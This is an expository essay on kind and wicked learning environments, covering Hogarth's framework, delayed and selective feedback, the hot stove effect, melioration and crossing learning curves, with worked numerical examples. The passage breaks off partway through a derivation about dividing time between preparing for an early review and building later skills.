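# Kind and wicked learning environments: when early feedback misleads about long-run performance

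## What makes a learning environment kind or wicked

A learning environment is kind when the feedback a learner receives matches, apart from random error, the situation in which the learner will later use the lesson. It is wicked when the two are systematically mismatched because some of the feedback is missing, filtered, altered by the learner's own actions, or irrelevant. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition* to explain why long experience gives some people accurate intuitions and others only confidence. The learner can also be a company that expands whichever product had a good first quarter, or a computer program that repeats whatever earned it a reward. Timing often causes problems for all of these learners, because some results come early and others late, and the option that leads after a month may be the worst one after ten years.

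Hogarth's opening example was a story from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a doctor at a New York hospital became known for recognising typhoid fever early. He believed the disease showed in the tongue, so he felt his patients' tongues before making a forecast. His forecasts of typhoid always came true, but he was spreading the infection himself. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) quotes Thomas's verdict: "He was a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary" (the New York cook who infected dozens of people without falling ill).

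This doctor got plentiful, unambiguous feedback within weeks, which is excellent by most standards. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* reproduces a list of questions from Hogarth's book for people who want to check their own intuitions. They ask, among other things, how clear the feedback was, how soon it came, what part luck played, and whether anything compromised it, such as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The doctor's feedback was clear and fairly quick, so he would have found the problem only by asking whether it was compromised. To learn the truth, he needed patients whose tongues he had judged by eye or touched with clean hands, and his method never produced any.

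### Two settings and six ways to match them

Hogarth and colleagues trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth on how people stay confident despite poor judgment. The 2001 definition was based on the quality of feedback, which is accurate and plentiful in a kind environment and poor, misleading or absent in a wicked one. In the 2015 paper, Hogarth and colleagues made the definition more exact by comparing the contents of a learning setting, L, where someone gathers information, with those of a target setting, T, where that person uses it to predict or choose. They don't assume, as textbook statistics does, that a person draws a sample from the same population they then make a prediction about.

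The paper's running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job candidates. L holds the test scores and later performance of past applicants, and T holds the people now applying. The paper distinguishes six cases, of which two, A and B, are kind. In case A, L and T match perfectly and scores have a correlation of 1.0 with performance, so the manager can predict performance exactly from a score. In case B, chance also plays a part, so a graph of past employees' scores and performance forms an ellipse instead of a line. The manager will misjudge individuals, but in no consistent direction.

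The remaining cases are wicked. In case C, the learning setting leaves out relevant outcomes. The company never hired anyone who scored below 10, so the manager cannot know how low scorers would have done. Survivorship bias has the same structure, since failed businesses disappear and people who look only at the survivors overrate a new venture's chances. In case D, the learning setting includes outcomes that are no longer relevant. The local university has lowered its admission standards and its best graduates have stopped applying, but the manager hasn't noticed and still relies on records that include them. In case E, the two settings partly overlap, and the mismatch has a systematic cause. People who score above 10 get the job and then get excellent mentors, their work improves, and the manager credits the test. Self-fulfilling prophecies like the typhoid doctor's belong here. In case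 F, the two settings have nothing in common, as when the manager goes by physical appearance, which has no relation to performance.

Chance can ruin a prediction, but chance alone leaves an environment kind because random error shrinks with experience. A systematic mismatch between the learning setting and the target does not shrink. Suppose every observation in the learning setting equals the true target value, plus a fixed bias *b*, plus random error with standard deviation σ. The average of *n* observations then misses the target by *b*, give or take roughly σ/√*n*. If σ is 20 and *b* is 5, the random part is about 10 after 4 observations, which is enough to hide the bias. After 400 observations, the random part is about 1 and the bias is still 5, so more experience has mostly made the learner more confident in the wrong number. If *b* were zero, the same 400 observations would have given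 an accurate estimate.

Hogarth and colleagues concede that two labels are too few, because kindness varies by degree. They rank case A as kinder than B, and B as kinder than E or F. They also admit that a person can predict worse in a very noisy case B than in a mild case C. The label is therefore a poor guide to how large the errors will be, but a better guide to the remedy, because a learner in a noisy environment needs more data while a learner in a wicked one needs different data.

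In this framework, whether a learning environment is kind depends on the relation between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they learned, not on the place or profession. If the typhoid doctor had only wanted to predict which of the patients he had touched would fall ill, his experience would have served him well. It misled him about whether a patient's tongue revealed the disease.

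### When the target setting is the long run

When the two settings differ in time, the learning setting is the early period and the target setting is the long run. The same manager might review new employees at six months but care about how they will be doing at five years. In the kind version, six-month results scatter around five-year results, and the manager only has to average over enough people. The wicked versions correspond to the cases above. If the company dismisses everyone who looks weak at six months, nobody finds out which slow starters would have flourished. If new employees get extra help in their first months and then lose it, the early reviews measure the effect of that help.

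Now suppose that people who settle in quickly score higher on the test, but later success in the job depends on knowledge that takes years to build and that these people tend not to bother learning. High scorers then lead at six months and trail at five years, which is a rank reversal. Each six-month review may still be perfectly accurate about the first six months. The six-case scheme has no separate category for rank reversals because it sorts information by what overlaps, not by the direction of the resulting error. A mismatch can weaken, erase or reverse the link between early and late results, and which of these happens is an empirical question in each domain.

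An environment that changes over time is not necessarily wicked. Hogarth and colleagues did not analyze changing environments in detail, and they think such environments will usually fall under case E. But they count one as kind if a learner can infer the pattern of change from the learning setting, as with the seasons. Someone who opens an ice-cream stand in April and mistakes the rise in sales through July for steady growth will be wrong by November. An owner in the same market with three years of records would not make this mistake, because that owner's learning setting includes the whole cycle.

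### Noisy, delayed, missing and inverted feedback

People who complain of bad feedback may mean any of four things, and the four do different damage.

Noisy feedback is right on average but wrong in many single instances, so it can mislead a beginner for a while. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (2017) describes a game in which values appear one at a time and the player tries to stop on the best. Some players passed up a value they should have taken but won their first game anyway. In the second game, they tended to make more errors than players who had made the same mistake and lost, but by the fifth game they were doing just as well. Noisy feedback doesn't have to make people overconfident, either. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and National Weather Service forecasters,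 who all work with uncertain events but regularly learn how their judgments turned out.

Delayed feedback can be entirely accurate, so delay alone need not mislead anyone. Commoncog recommends writing down each decision and the reasons for it, then reviewing the notes when the outcome is known. A person who does this loses only time. But delay can lead to other problems. Many actions and accidents happen between the decision and the result, which complicates credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a later outcome. A learner who has to act in the meantime will also be tempted to rely on some early measure instead.

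An environment can also be wicked because some feedback never arrives. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's comparison of a meteorologist with an emergency-room doctor. The meteorologist soon finds out whether it rained, and the forecast has no effect on the rain. The doctor sees how a patient responds in the first hours, but not what happens after the patient goes home or to another ward. The treatment also changes the response that serves as feedback, so the doctor's environment has two faults. Learners can also cause feedback to be missing, as in the hot stove effect, where someone has bad luck with an option early on, avoids it permanently, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the impression.

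Machine learners face the same gap when a long task gives a reward only at the end and the program never gets that far. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) reports that adding informative feedback along the way improved the training of AI agents on several benchmarks. On one of them, though, two small models never earned a positive reward even with the extra feedback, and their training stayed stuck.

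Inverted feedback favours the wrong option, but it does arrive, often promptly, so the learner has no reason to feel uninformed. An experiment in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether this is worse than having no feedback, though it did not test learning over many trials. AI agents answered questions by looking things up, and the experiment varied only whether each search returned the right evidence, no evidence or paragraphs from the wrong pages. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 65.8 out of 100 with the right evidence, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with the wrong paragraphs. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7 in the same three conditions.

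The wrong paragraphs were mostly off the subject, so they misled the agent without consistently pointing to an opposite answer. When the researchers used wrong evidence on a closely related topic, Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher, at 9.5, but still less than half its score with no evidence. The same model recovered to 39.1 when only the early evidence was wrong and later searches could return good pages.

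*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) ranks learning problems by the feedback available. It puts no feedback at the lowest level, just below adversarial feedback, where the environment works against the learner or the target shifts as the learner learns. Its reason is that an adversarial environment still contains the information needed to tell rival hypotheses apart, and a sufficiently adaptive method could in principle extract it, while with no feedback the hypotheses look identical whatever the learner does. This ranking and the opposite one, which treats misleading feedback as worse than none, can both be right. Missing feedback limits what any learner could find out more than misleading feedback does, but misleading feedback does more harm to learners who believe it, as trial-and-error learners do by design because they repeat whatever was followed by good results.

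### Regular cues and the chance to learn them

The best-known use of Hogarth's distinction is in Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had spent his studying firefighters and others whose intuitions were very good. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

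A burning building probably shows some sign before it collapses, and an infant probably shows some sign of infection before the obvious symptoms, so experienced fire commanders and neonatal nurses can learn to recognise these signs. A stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict its course, so traders have no comparable signs to learn. An environment can be regular and still involve a lot of luck. Kahneman and Klein class poker as a high-validity game because good players reliably find favourable bets, even though they lose many of them.

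Kahneman and Klein distinguish irregular environments from wicked ones, which have observable regularities that mislead. This distinction exposes a gap between their framework and that of Hogarth and colleagues. Past spins of a fair roulette wheel match future spins apart from random error, so roulette is kind by Hogarth and colleagues' 2015 definition, yet nobody gets better at predicting it. Hogarth and colleagues call kindness a necessary condition for accurate inference, but it is not sufficient. The environment must also provide valid cues, as Kahneman and Klein require.

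Kahneman and Klein's account of overconfidence also largely concerns the difference between short-term and long-term judgments. A finance professional, a psychotherapist or an intelligence analyst may get ample feedback on short-term judgments and become justifiably confident in them, then carry that confidence over to long-term judgments, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skill at some tasks and lack of skill at others fractionated expertise, and consider it the rule. People cannot tell by introspection where their skill ends, because an unfounded intuition feels the same as a sound one.

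David Epstein's book *Range* later popularized the terms, and many readers came to think of whole fields as kind, like chess, or wicked, like business. Commoncog objects that this confuses wickedness with a lack of structure. In an ill-structured field, cases that share a name vary greatly; no two instances of "competitive advantage" look much alike. This variation is in the subject matter, and a person can still study such a field with good records of how decisions turned out, or study an orderly field with no feedback. For example, medicine has valid cues for disease, but the emergency room is a bad place to learn them.

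The objection fits the two-settings framework, which does not mention fields, and it means learners can do something about their environment. Investors can keep journals of their decisions, and Hogarth and Soyer built kind environments by letting people watch simulated outcomes. But better records can only recover cues that exist. If Kahneman and Klein are right about stock prices, the market contains no valid cues for a stock picker's journal to recover. Commoncog claims only that such habits help somewhat.

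Wicked environments are also different from "wicked problems," a term the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used in 1973 for social problems that cannot be definitively stated or finally solved.

### Horizon and discount factor

A learner with perfectly accurate feedback can still do badly in the long run by giving late results little weight. The study of reward-driven learning describes this weighting with two terms. The horizon is how far ahead the learner counts results when judging an action. With a horizon of 30 days, a loss on day 31 counts for nothing. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, so a reward *t* steps away has the weight γ to the power *t*.

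Small differences in the discount factor γ matter a lot. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight, and one fifty steps away keeps about half of one per cent. When γ is 0.99, the figures are about 90 and 61 per cent. If two learners both know exactly that they can take 5 points now or 10 points after ten steps, the one with a γ of 0.9 values the later reward at about 3.5 points and takes the 5, while the one with a γ of 0.99 values it at about 9 and waits.

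A wicked environment and a short horizon can therefore produce the same behaviour for different reasons. In a wicked environment, a learner may take the early winner because they never see the late results, and a longer horizon would not help. A learner with a short horizon may take it even with complete records, because they give the late results almost no weight. An observer cannot tell from the choice alone which reason applies.

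## Theory: how trial and error goes wrong when feedback is late or selective

In a formal model, a wicked environment is easy to distinguish from a short horizon, because the modeller decides what the learner sees and how much weight late results get. In the models below, trial-and-error learners record every payoff correctly but often still end up with the worse option. Some stop collecting evidence too soon. Others change the options' payoffs through their own past choices, or get results so late that they credit the wrong action.

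### Selective sampling and the hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do it again, but will never sit on a cold one either. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named the hot stove effect after this remark. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), they argue that repeating successful actions is enough to produce caution and resistance to change, which people usually explain by a dislike of risk or novelty.

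Suppose a safe option always pays 0, and a risky option pays +3 or −1 with equal chance. The risky option averages +1 per trial, so anyone who knew the odds would always choose it. A learner who doesn't know the odds starts with the risky option, keeps a running total of its payoffs, and switches to the safe option for good as soon as the total falls below zero.

Let *q* be the probability that this learner eventually quits. Half the time the first trial pays −1 and they quit at once. The other half of the time it pays +3, and the total must then fall by four points, to −1, before they quit. Losses come one point at a time, so the total has to make four separate one-point descents. Each of them has probability *q*, because each is the same problem as the original one, and all four together have probability *q*⁴. Therefore

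*q* = 1/2 + *q*⁴/2,

which gives a *q* of about 0.54. (The equation also has the solution *q* = 1, but that one applies only to options that don't make money on average.) So more than half of all learners permanently abandon the better option, and about nine in ten of those who quit do so after a single trial.

After one trial, half of the learners think the risky option pays +3 and half think it pays −1. The true average is +1, so both groups are wrong by 2 points, in opposite directions. Learners who start with the high estimate keep choosing the option, and new results pull their estimate down towards +1. Those who start with the low estimate stop choosing it, so they get no new results to correct their error. In the long run, about 46 per cent of learners have the right estimate and most of the others still think the option pays −1. The average estimate across all learners is about −0.05,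 slightly below the safe option's payoff, even though each learner has correctly averaged the results they saw.

Few real learners avoid an option completely. An employer who prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when the first doesn't supply enough. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias survives in this milder case. A learner tries an option *k* times, then takes a large second sample of *h* trials if the first average was above zero and a small one of *l* trials if it was not. At the end they average everything. If payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true mean of zero and standard deviation σ, the expected final average is

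−σ√*k* (*h* − *l*) / [√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)].

This is negative whenever *h* is larger than *l*, and it grows with σ, so learners underrate more variable options by more. For example, suppose an option's true value is 0, and learners try it twice, then ten more times after a good start or once more after a bad one. Learners whose first average was +1 end with an average of 2/12, or about 0.17, while those whose first average was −1 end with an average of −2/3, because they have fewer new results to dilute the first two. With σ equal to 1, the average over all learners is −0.14, and about 59 per cent of them finish with an estimate below the true value.

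Denrell proves that the average estimate is too low for any payoff distribution, provided that better first results always lead to larger second samples. Giving extra weight to recent results doesn't remove the bias. If the learner instead retests only after a disappointing result, the average estimate is too high. The bias fades as trials accumulate if the learner never stops sampling altogether, but the learners who quit in the first example never correct their estimates.

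Allowing for sample size does not fully solve this problem. A Bayesian learner allows for it by starting from a correct prior, meaning a correct picture of how good such options usually are, and moving away from it only as far as the evidence warrants. Denrell finds that Bayesian learners' estimates are right on average, but that with normal distributions most of them end up below the average value of the options being learned about. Learners with a poor first impression collect little further evidence, so few of their estimates climb back above that average. Learners with a good first impression collect a lot, and some of their estimates drop below it. The remaining high estimates are far enough above the average to offset the low ones, so whether to call this pattern a bias is partly a matter of taste.

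### What protects a learner from early bad luck

The simplest protection is to quit less readily. If the learner in the first example quits only when the total reaches −4, the total has to fall by one point four times over, so the chance of abandoning the better option drops to *q*⁴, or about 9 per cent. If they commit to twenty trials before applying the original rule, it drops to about 1.6 per cent. Denrell and March argue more generally that learners who adapt more slowly, less precisely or more forgetfully remain more willing to take up risky and new activities.

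Compulsory trials also keep learners on options that really are bad. Suppose the risky option pays +1 or −3 and loses a point per trial on average. The original rule now works well, since the learner always quits with a loss of 3 points or less. With twenty compulsory trials, the learner would lose about 20 points. A learner who doesn't yet know which kind of option they face has to choose between the risk of quitting a good option too early and the risk of staying with a bad one too long.

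Occasional retrials are a compromise. A learner who returns to the risky option on every twentieth trial can't permanently abandon a good one, because its running total rises by an average of one point per retrial and will eventually climb back above zero. This may take a long time, though, and if the option is bad, the retrials lower the learner's score on average.

Seeing forgone payoffs (what the unchosen option would have paid) corrects the error without the person having to try that option again. Someone who quit the risky option after one loss then sees it pay +3 about half the time and revises their estimate. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows formally that information about forgone payoffs increases risk taking. An investor can get this information by looking up the price of a share they sold last year, but a personnel manager has no record of how rejected applicants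 would have performed.

The same paper shows that even a learner who follows an optimal policy, and who is indifferent to risk as such, may come to prefer a sure thing to an uncertain option with the same average and a symmetrical spread of payoffs. If exploring has a drawback, an optimal policy has to stop exploring at some point, and some learners will have had bad luck with the uncertain option before then. The bias can reverse if the uncertain option usually yields a little more than its average and occasionally much less. Most short runs of experience with such an option include none of the very low payoffs, so learners may come to overvalue it.

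### Payoffs that depend on past choices

In the hot stove examples, the learner's past choices did not affect how rewarding each option was, but in many real-life decisions they do. A run is unpleasant for someone who never runs and fairly pleasant for someone who runs every day, so how much a person enjoys a run today depends on their choices over the last few months.

In a second example, the learner picks a long-term or a short-term option on each trial. Let *f* be the share of their last ten choices that were long-term. The long-term option gives 10*f* points and the short-term option gives 10*f* + 3, so the short-term option always gives 3 points more on the current trial. But a learner who always chooses it ends up with an *f* of 0 and earns 3 points a trial, while one who always chooses the long-term option ends up with an *f* of 1 and earns 10.

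Now suppose someone who has always chosen short-term switches to long-term and sticks with it:

| Trial after the switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff after switching | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Payoff from not switching | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running difference | −3 | −5 | −6 | −6 | −5 | −3 | 0 | +4 |

A person who switches from always choosing the short-term option to always choosing the long-term one earns less than before for three trials and the same as before on the fourth. They recover their losses only after the seventh trial, and the payoff reaches its full value of 10 on the eleventh. Anyone who reviews the change after three or four trials will conclude that it failed. A person who makes the opposite switch gets 13, 12 and 11 points on the first three trials instead of the usual 10, and will probably conclude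 that it worked.

More data won't necessarily help. If the learner mixes the two options at random and compares their average payoffs, the short-term option will be about 3 points ahead whether there are a hundred trials or a million. Testing the options in alternating blocks of ten trials makes the comparison worse. In a long-term block that follows a short-term block, the payoffs rise from 0 to 9 and average 4.5. In the next short-term block, they fall from 13 to 4 and average 8.5, because *f* starts high after the long-term block. The blocks have to be sixteen trials long before the long-term option has the higher average. If the learner instead discards the first ten trials of every block, the averages correctly show the long-term option ahead, 10 to 3.

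How much the learner cares about the future matters too. One long-term choice costs 3 points now and adds 1 point to each of the next ten payoffs, whichever options they pick later. With a discount factor γ, it is worth making only if

γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰ > 3,

and this holds when γ is above about 0.76. At a γ of 0.7, the ten later points are worth about 2.3 points now, so even a perfectly informed learner should choose short-term every time. At 0.9 they are worth about 5.9. The end of the task matters in the same way. With only two trials left after the present one, a long-term choice can bring back at most 2 of the 3 points it costs.

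The psychologist Richard Herrnstein called the habit of taking whichever option currently pays more melioration. A meliorating learner keeps shifting towards the better-paying option until the two pay equally or the learner is choosing only one. In the ten-choice example the gap never closes, so this learner ends at an *f* of 0 with 3 points a trial, the worst of all the steady mixtures. If the gap did close at some mixture, the learner would stop there, even if both options paid badly at that point.

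Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, apply the idea to choices that people spread over time, such as how often to exercise, how much to save and how much to spend on lottery tickets. They argue that these choices can be reliably suboptimal by the person's own preferences. A meliorating learner acts like someone with a γ of 0, but may care a great deal about the future and not count the effect of today's choice on tomorrow's payoffs. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, call such effects internalities. An internality is a cost or benefit that a choice has for the same person later, whereas an externality is a cost that it imposes on others. They studied internalities by paying volunteers to choose between two alternatives whose rates of pay depended on the volunteers' own recent choices.

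A later task, "Farming on Mars", is close to the ten-choice example. *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning* (Zaval and Gureckis, 2010) describes it as a choice between two robots that produce oxygen. The short-term robot always produces 10 points more than the long-term one, but both payoffs can shift by up to 70 points depending on how many of the last nine choices were long-term. In effect the task has ten states, one for each possible count from 0 to 9, and the player sees the same two buttons in all of them, which engineers call perceptual aliasing. Zaval and Gureckis compare this to a hotel where every floor is decorated identically, so guests can't tell which floor they are on.

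Aliasing explains why the long-term option is hard to learn even for someone patient. Learners who can't see the count find that payoffs drift up and down for no obvious reason, while the short-term option is reliably better at any given moment. If they could see the count, they would notice that the same option pays well in some states and badly in others, and that long-term choices lead to the good states. This is why the researchers gave some players a row of lights that showed the current state. How much such lights help people is a question for the laboratory evidence.

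### Delay between allocation and result

In the ten-choice example, a learner could see some benefit by the second trial. If the benefit takes months, early results may contain no sign of it. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, modelled this problem after fieldwork in a manufacturing company. Its managers could meet their targets by pressing people to work harder or by giving them time for maintenance and process improvement. Pressure raised output at once, but the breakdowns from neglected machines came later. Managers came to believe that pressure worked, that improvement programmes didn't, and that their workers were lazy.

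The model makes the learning task as easy as possible apart from the delay. A decision-maker divides 100 units of a resource, such as workers' time, among three activities, and the payoff is

*A*₁^(1/2) × *A*₂^(1/3) × *A*₃^(1/6),

where each *A* is the amount that an activity receives. If we draw the payoff as height above a map of all possible divisions, we get a smooth hill with a single top, at 50, 33.3 and 16.7 units. There are no lesser peaks to get stuck on, so anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the best division.

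Rahmandad and colleagues tested four kinds of learner. The first gives more to activities that received a lot when payoffs were high. The second tries nearby divisions at random and keeps any improvement. The third works out whether doing more of each activity has gone with higher payoffs. The fourth has a large advantage because it knows the payoff formula and only has to estimate the exponents by regression. With no delays, the learners' average payoffs after 240 periods ranged from about 94 to nearly 100 per cent of the maximum, compared with 74.5 per cent for picking a division at random and never changing it.

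The researchers then delayed the effect of the first and most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the learners still assumed it was immediate. As the delay grew, all four learners fell below 74.5 per cent and did worse than if they had not learned at all.

Under the payoff formula, cutting the delayed activity misleads managers because it raises the payoff before lowering it. Suppose a manager starts at the best division, with a payoff of 36.4, and cuts the delayed activity from 50 units to 40, so that the amounts are 40, 40 and 20. The delayed activity still works at its old strength of 50 at first, so the payoff rises to 39.8. When the delay runs out, the payoff falls to 35.6, below where it began. By then the manager may have made several more cuts, each with its own early reward, and will probably blame the fall on something recent. Putting units back to correct the mistake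 lowers the payoff before raising it.

Learners who have gone downhill in this way may also stop there, because in the model they experiment less when their recent experiments have brought no improvement. Rahmandad and colleagues describe a plant manager who expects an improvement programme to work within three months when it takes about a year. After three months output is lower than before, because people have spent time on the programme instead of on production, so the manager cuts the programme and output recovers. Further cuts eventually do noticeable damage. If this happens slowly enough, the manager reaches a division of time between the programme and production where a change in either direction seems to make things worse. The manager mistakes this for the best division and stops experimenting.

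The result held across 3,000 further simulations in which Rahmandad and colleagues varied the true delay, the delay that learners assumed and the details of each learning method. Each extra period of error about the delay lowered the final payoff by about 2.6 percentage points for the learner given the formula, and by about 0.7 for the simplest learner. The learner given the formula still had the highest average payoff, but it lost the most from each period of error, perhaps because it draws the strongest conclusions from its data.

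The researchers concede that their learners can't question the assumed delay, only the division of resources, though a sensible manager would arguably question both. They leave this to later work but doubt that questioning the delay would be easy. Economists needed decades to agree on the length of delays in capital investment, and a manager who has settled on a false peak gets no signal that anything is wrong. I find their doubt reasonable for a manager with one plant and no outside comparison, but a company with several plants could notice that one does much better.

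Correct beliefs about the delay don't solve the problem either. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated organisations that keep track of all their actions throughout the delay. On each turn an organisation chooses among three actions. With a delay of *K* periods, the best strategy is to take an unrewarded action *K* times in a row and then a different action that yields 1. Rahmandad gives two reasons why organisations rarely find this strategy. The number of situations they have to learn about grows exponentially with the delay, from 3 possible histories when *K* is 1 to 729 when *K* is 6. The unrewarded steps also look worthless until an organisation has completed the whole sequence, so most organisations give up on them early.

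Even after Rahmandad tuned the learning settings for the best results, the share of organisations that performed optimally at the end fell from 76 per cent with a delay of one period to about 1 per cent with a delay of six. The rest typically got stuck repeating an inferior cycle of actions, which varied between organisations depending on which actions had happened to produce good results early.

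Long exploration did solve this problem. When organisations spent the first 60 per cent of their time choosing evenly among actions they had already tried, 84 per cent of them performed optimally even with a delay of six periods. But this exploratory phase lasted 14,400 periods, or 1,200 years if each period is a month.

### When only the last step pays

In some tasks, the early steps produce no result of their own. A chess player gets no points for a strong opening, and a drug company earns nothing from choosing the right molecule until years of tests are over. The learner then has a pure credit assignment problem. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, model it as a search through 1,024 states. Each state is a row of ten switches, and on each turn the learner flips one switch or does nothing. Only the state with all ten switches on gives a reward. The learner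 can't tell how close it is to that state, and its first attempt to reach it takes more than 1,000 turns on average.

A learner that reinforces only the action right before a reward learns only the last step. After 100 attempts from random starting points, it still needs about 192 turns to solve the problem, because it can't use what it has learned until it happens to reach a state next to the solution.

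The alternative is to treat a promising position as a kind of reward. After taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′, the learner updates its estimate *Q* of the action's value:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *R* is any immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best known action in the new state, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose the solution gives a reward of 1, α is 0.2 and γ is 0.9. The first success gives the final step a value of 0.2. The next time the learner reaches the state before that final step, the step that led there gets a value of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.036, although it brought no immediate reward. Over many attempts, value spreads backwards from the solution. After 100 attempts this learner needs about 22 turns instead of 192. With γ set to 0, value does not spread, and the learner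 knows only the last step.

Denrell and colleagues tested a learner that passed credit back 30 steps after each success. It improved faster at first than a learner that passed credit back one step at a time, but then it levelled off and the one-step learner eventually overtook it. This rank reversal happened because most of the 30 steps before an early success were random wandering, so the learner made habits of chance moves, which the researchers call superstitious learning.

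Outside advice can cause a similar problem. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* puts learners in a comparable labyrinth and gives some of them clues about what to do at certain points. Having many clues helped, but learners with only a few could do worse than learners with none. Those with few clues came to overvalue any step that led to a point with a clue, even when it took them away from the goal. The paper suggests withholding clues until the learner has gained some experience.

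### Which learners escape

The hot stove effect requires that learners find out about an option only by choosing it, and that they choose it less after bad results. Learners who sample on a fixed schedule, or who see the payoffs of options they didn't choose, avoid the bias.

Neither of these remedies works in the ten-choice example. Seeing forgone payoffs would only show the learner that the short-term option pays 3 points more on every trial, and a fixed schedule of alternating ten-trial blocks exaggerates that option's lead. The trap depends on the learner crediting each payoff only to the latest choice. A learner can escape, but only if it keeps track of *f*, passes value back from good states to the choices that led there, as the better labyrinth learner does, and is patient enough (γ above 0.76).

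The labyrinth learner has to recognise states it has visited before. If many states look alike, as in the identical hotel corridors, it will give credit to the wrong ones. It also has to reach the solution by luck at least once, because until then there is no value to pass back.

The false peak in the plant manager's case arises only if the manager is wrong about the delay and experiments less when experiments seem to bring nothing. A manager who kept each allocation of resources in place until all its effects had arrived before recording the payoff would see the true peak and could work toward it. But with a delay of 16 periods, the simulation's 240 periods leave room for only about fourteen such tests.

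## Theory: why an early measurement can point the wrong way

The learners in the models above went wrong by acting on their own results. An evaluator can go wrong just by comparing scores. Suppose a company has accurate six-month scores for all its new employees and wants to know who will be ahead after five years. If both scores use the same scale, an employee's late score, *L*, equals the early score, *E*, plus the gain in between, *G*. Then

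Cov(*E*, *L*) = Var(*E*) + Cov(*E*, *G*).

Var, the variance, measures spread. Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Their sum is negative only if each extra early point goes with a later gain that is smaller by more than one point. Employees who start 10 points behind the leaders and then gain 6 points more than them are still 4 points behind. They would have to gain over 10 points more than the leaders to overtake them.

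### Curves that cross

Slow learners can make up that much ground if they also have more room to improve. Let a learner's performance after time *t* be

*A*(1 − e^(−*kt*)),

where *A* is the ceiling that performance approaches and *k* is the speed of approach. Early on, while *kt* is small, this is roughly *Akt*. Late performance is simply *A*. In logarithms, the early score is log *A* + log *k* + log *t* and the late score is log *A*. Since *t* is the same for everyone, the covariance of the two is

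Var(log *A*) + Cov(log *A*, log *k*).

Dividing by Var(log *A*) gives 1 + β, where β is the slope of the regression line that predicts log *k* from log *A*. The early measure therefore correlates negatively with the late one only if β is below −1, meaning that learners with a 1 per cent higher ceiling are on average more than 1 per cent slower. If they are only half a per cent slower, they still lead early, and if they are exactly 1 per cent slower, the early score is uncorrelated with the ceiling.

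The condition β < −1 is hard to meet. The slope β equals the correlation between log *A* and log *k*, multiplied by the spread of log *k* and divided by the spread of log *A*. No correlation can be below −1, so speeds (*k*) have to vary more than ceilings (*A*) on the log scale. If they vary twice as much, the correlation has to be below −0.5.

Two learners who differ in this way might have ceilings of 0.9 and 0.6 and speeds of 0.02 and 0.1:

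| Time | Slow learner, ceiling 0.9 | Fast learner, ceiling 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The fast learner's lead is widest at about *t* = 15. From then on the slow learner improves faster, but the curves don't cross until about *t* = 55. An evaluator who compared recent gains instead of scores would favor the slow learner about 40 time units sooner.

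In principle, the evaluator could do better still and work out the ceilings from two early scores. If *P*₁ is the score at some time and *P*₂ the score at twice that time, the formula implies that

*A* = *P*₁ / (2 − *P*₂/*P*₁).

The slow learner scores 0.0856 at *t* = 5 and 0.163 at *t* = 10, and these two scores give the correct ceiling of 0.9. If the second score is measured as 0.160 instead, the estimate drops to 0.65. The same error of 0.003 lowers the fast learner's estimated ceiling only from 0.60 to 0.58. The evaluator can therefore see early that the fast learner will level off, but can't tell how high the slow learner will go, because its curve has hardly begun to bend.

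Some pairs of curves cross even when the early measure is a good guide. Suppose ceilings and speeds are unrelated, and their logarithms follow normal distributions with equal spread. The logarithms of the early and late scores then have a correlation of 0.71, but the early leader still finishes behind in one pair out of four. So a few cases of slow starters overtaking their rivals, or of crossings like those researchers have measured in machine-learning training runs, don't show that early results generally point the wrong way.

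### Time taken from what pays later

An early measure can also compete with the long-run outcome for the same hours. Suppose each new employee has ten spare hours a week to divide between preparing for the six-month review and learning skills that pay off later. Each weekly hour of preparation adds 1 point to the early score, and each hour of learning adds 2 points to the late score. Ability, *b*, adds equally to both. With *h* hours of preparation, the scores are

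*E* = *b* + *h* and *L* = *b* + 2(10 − *h*).

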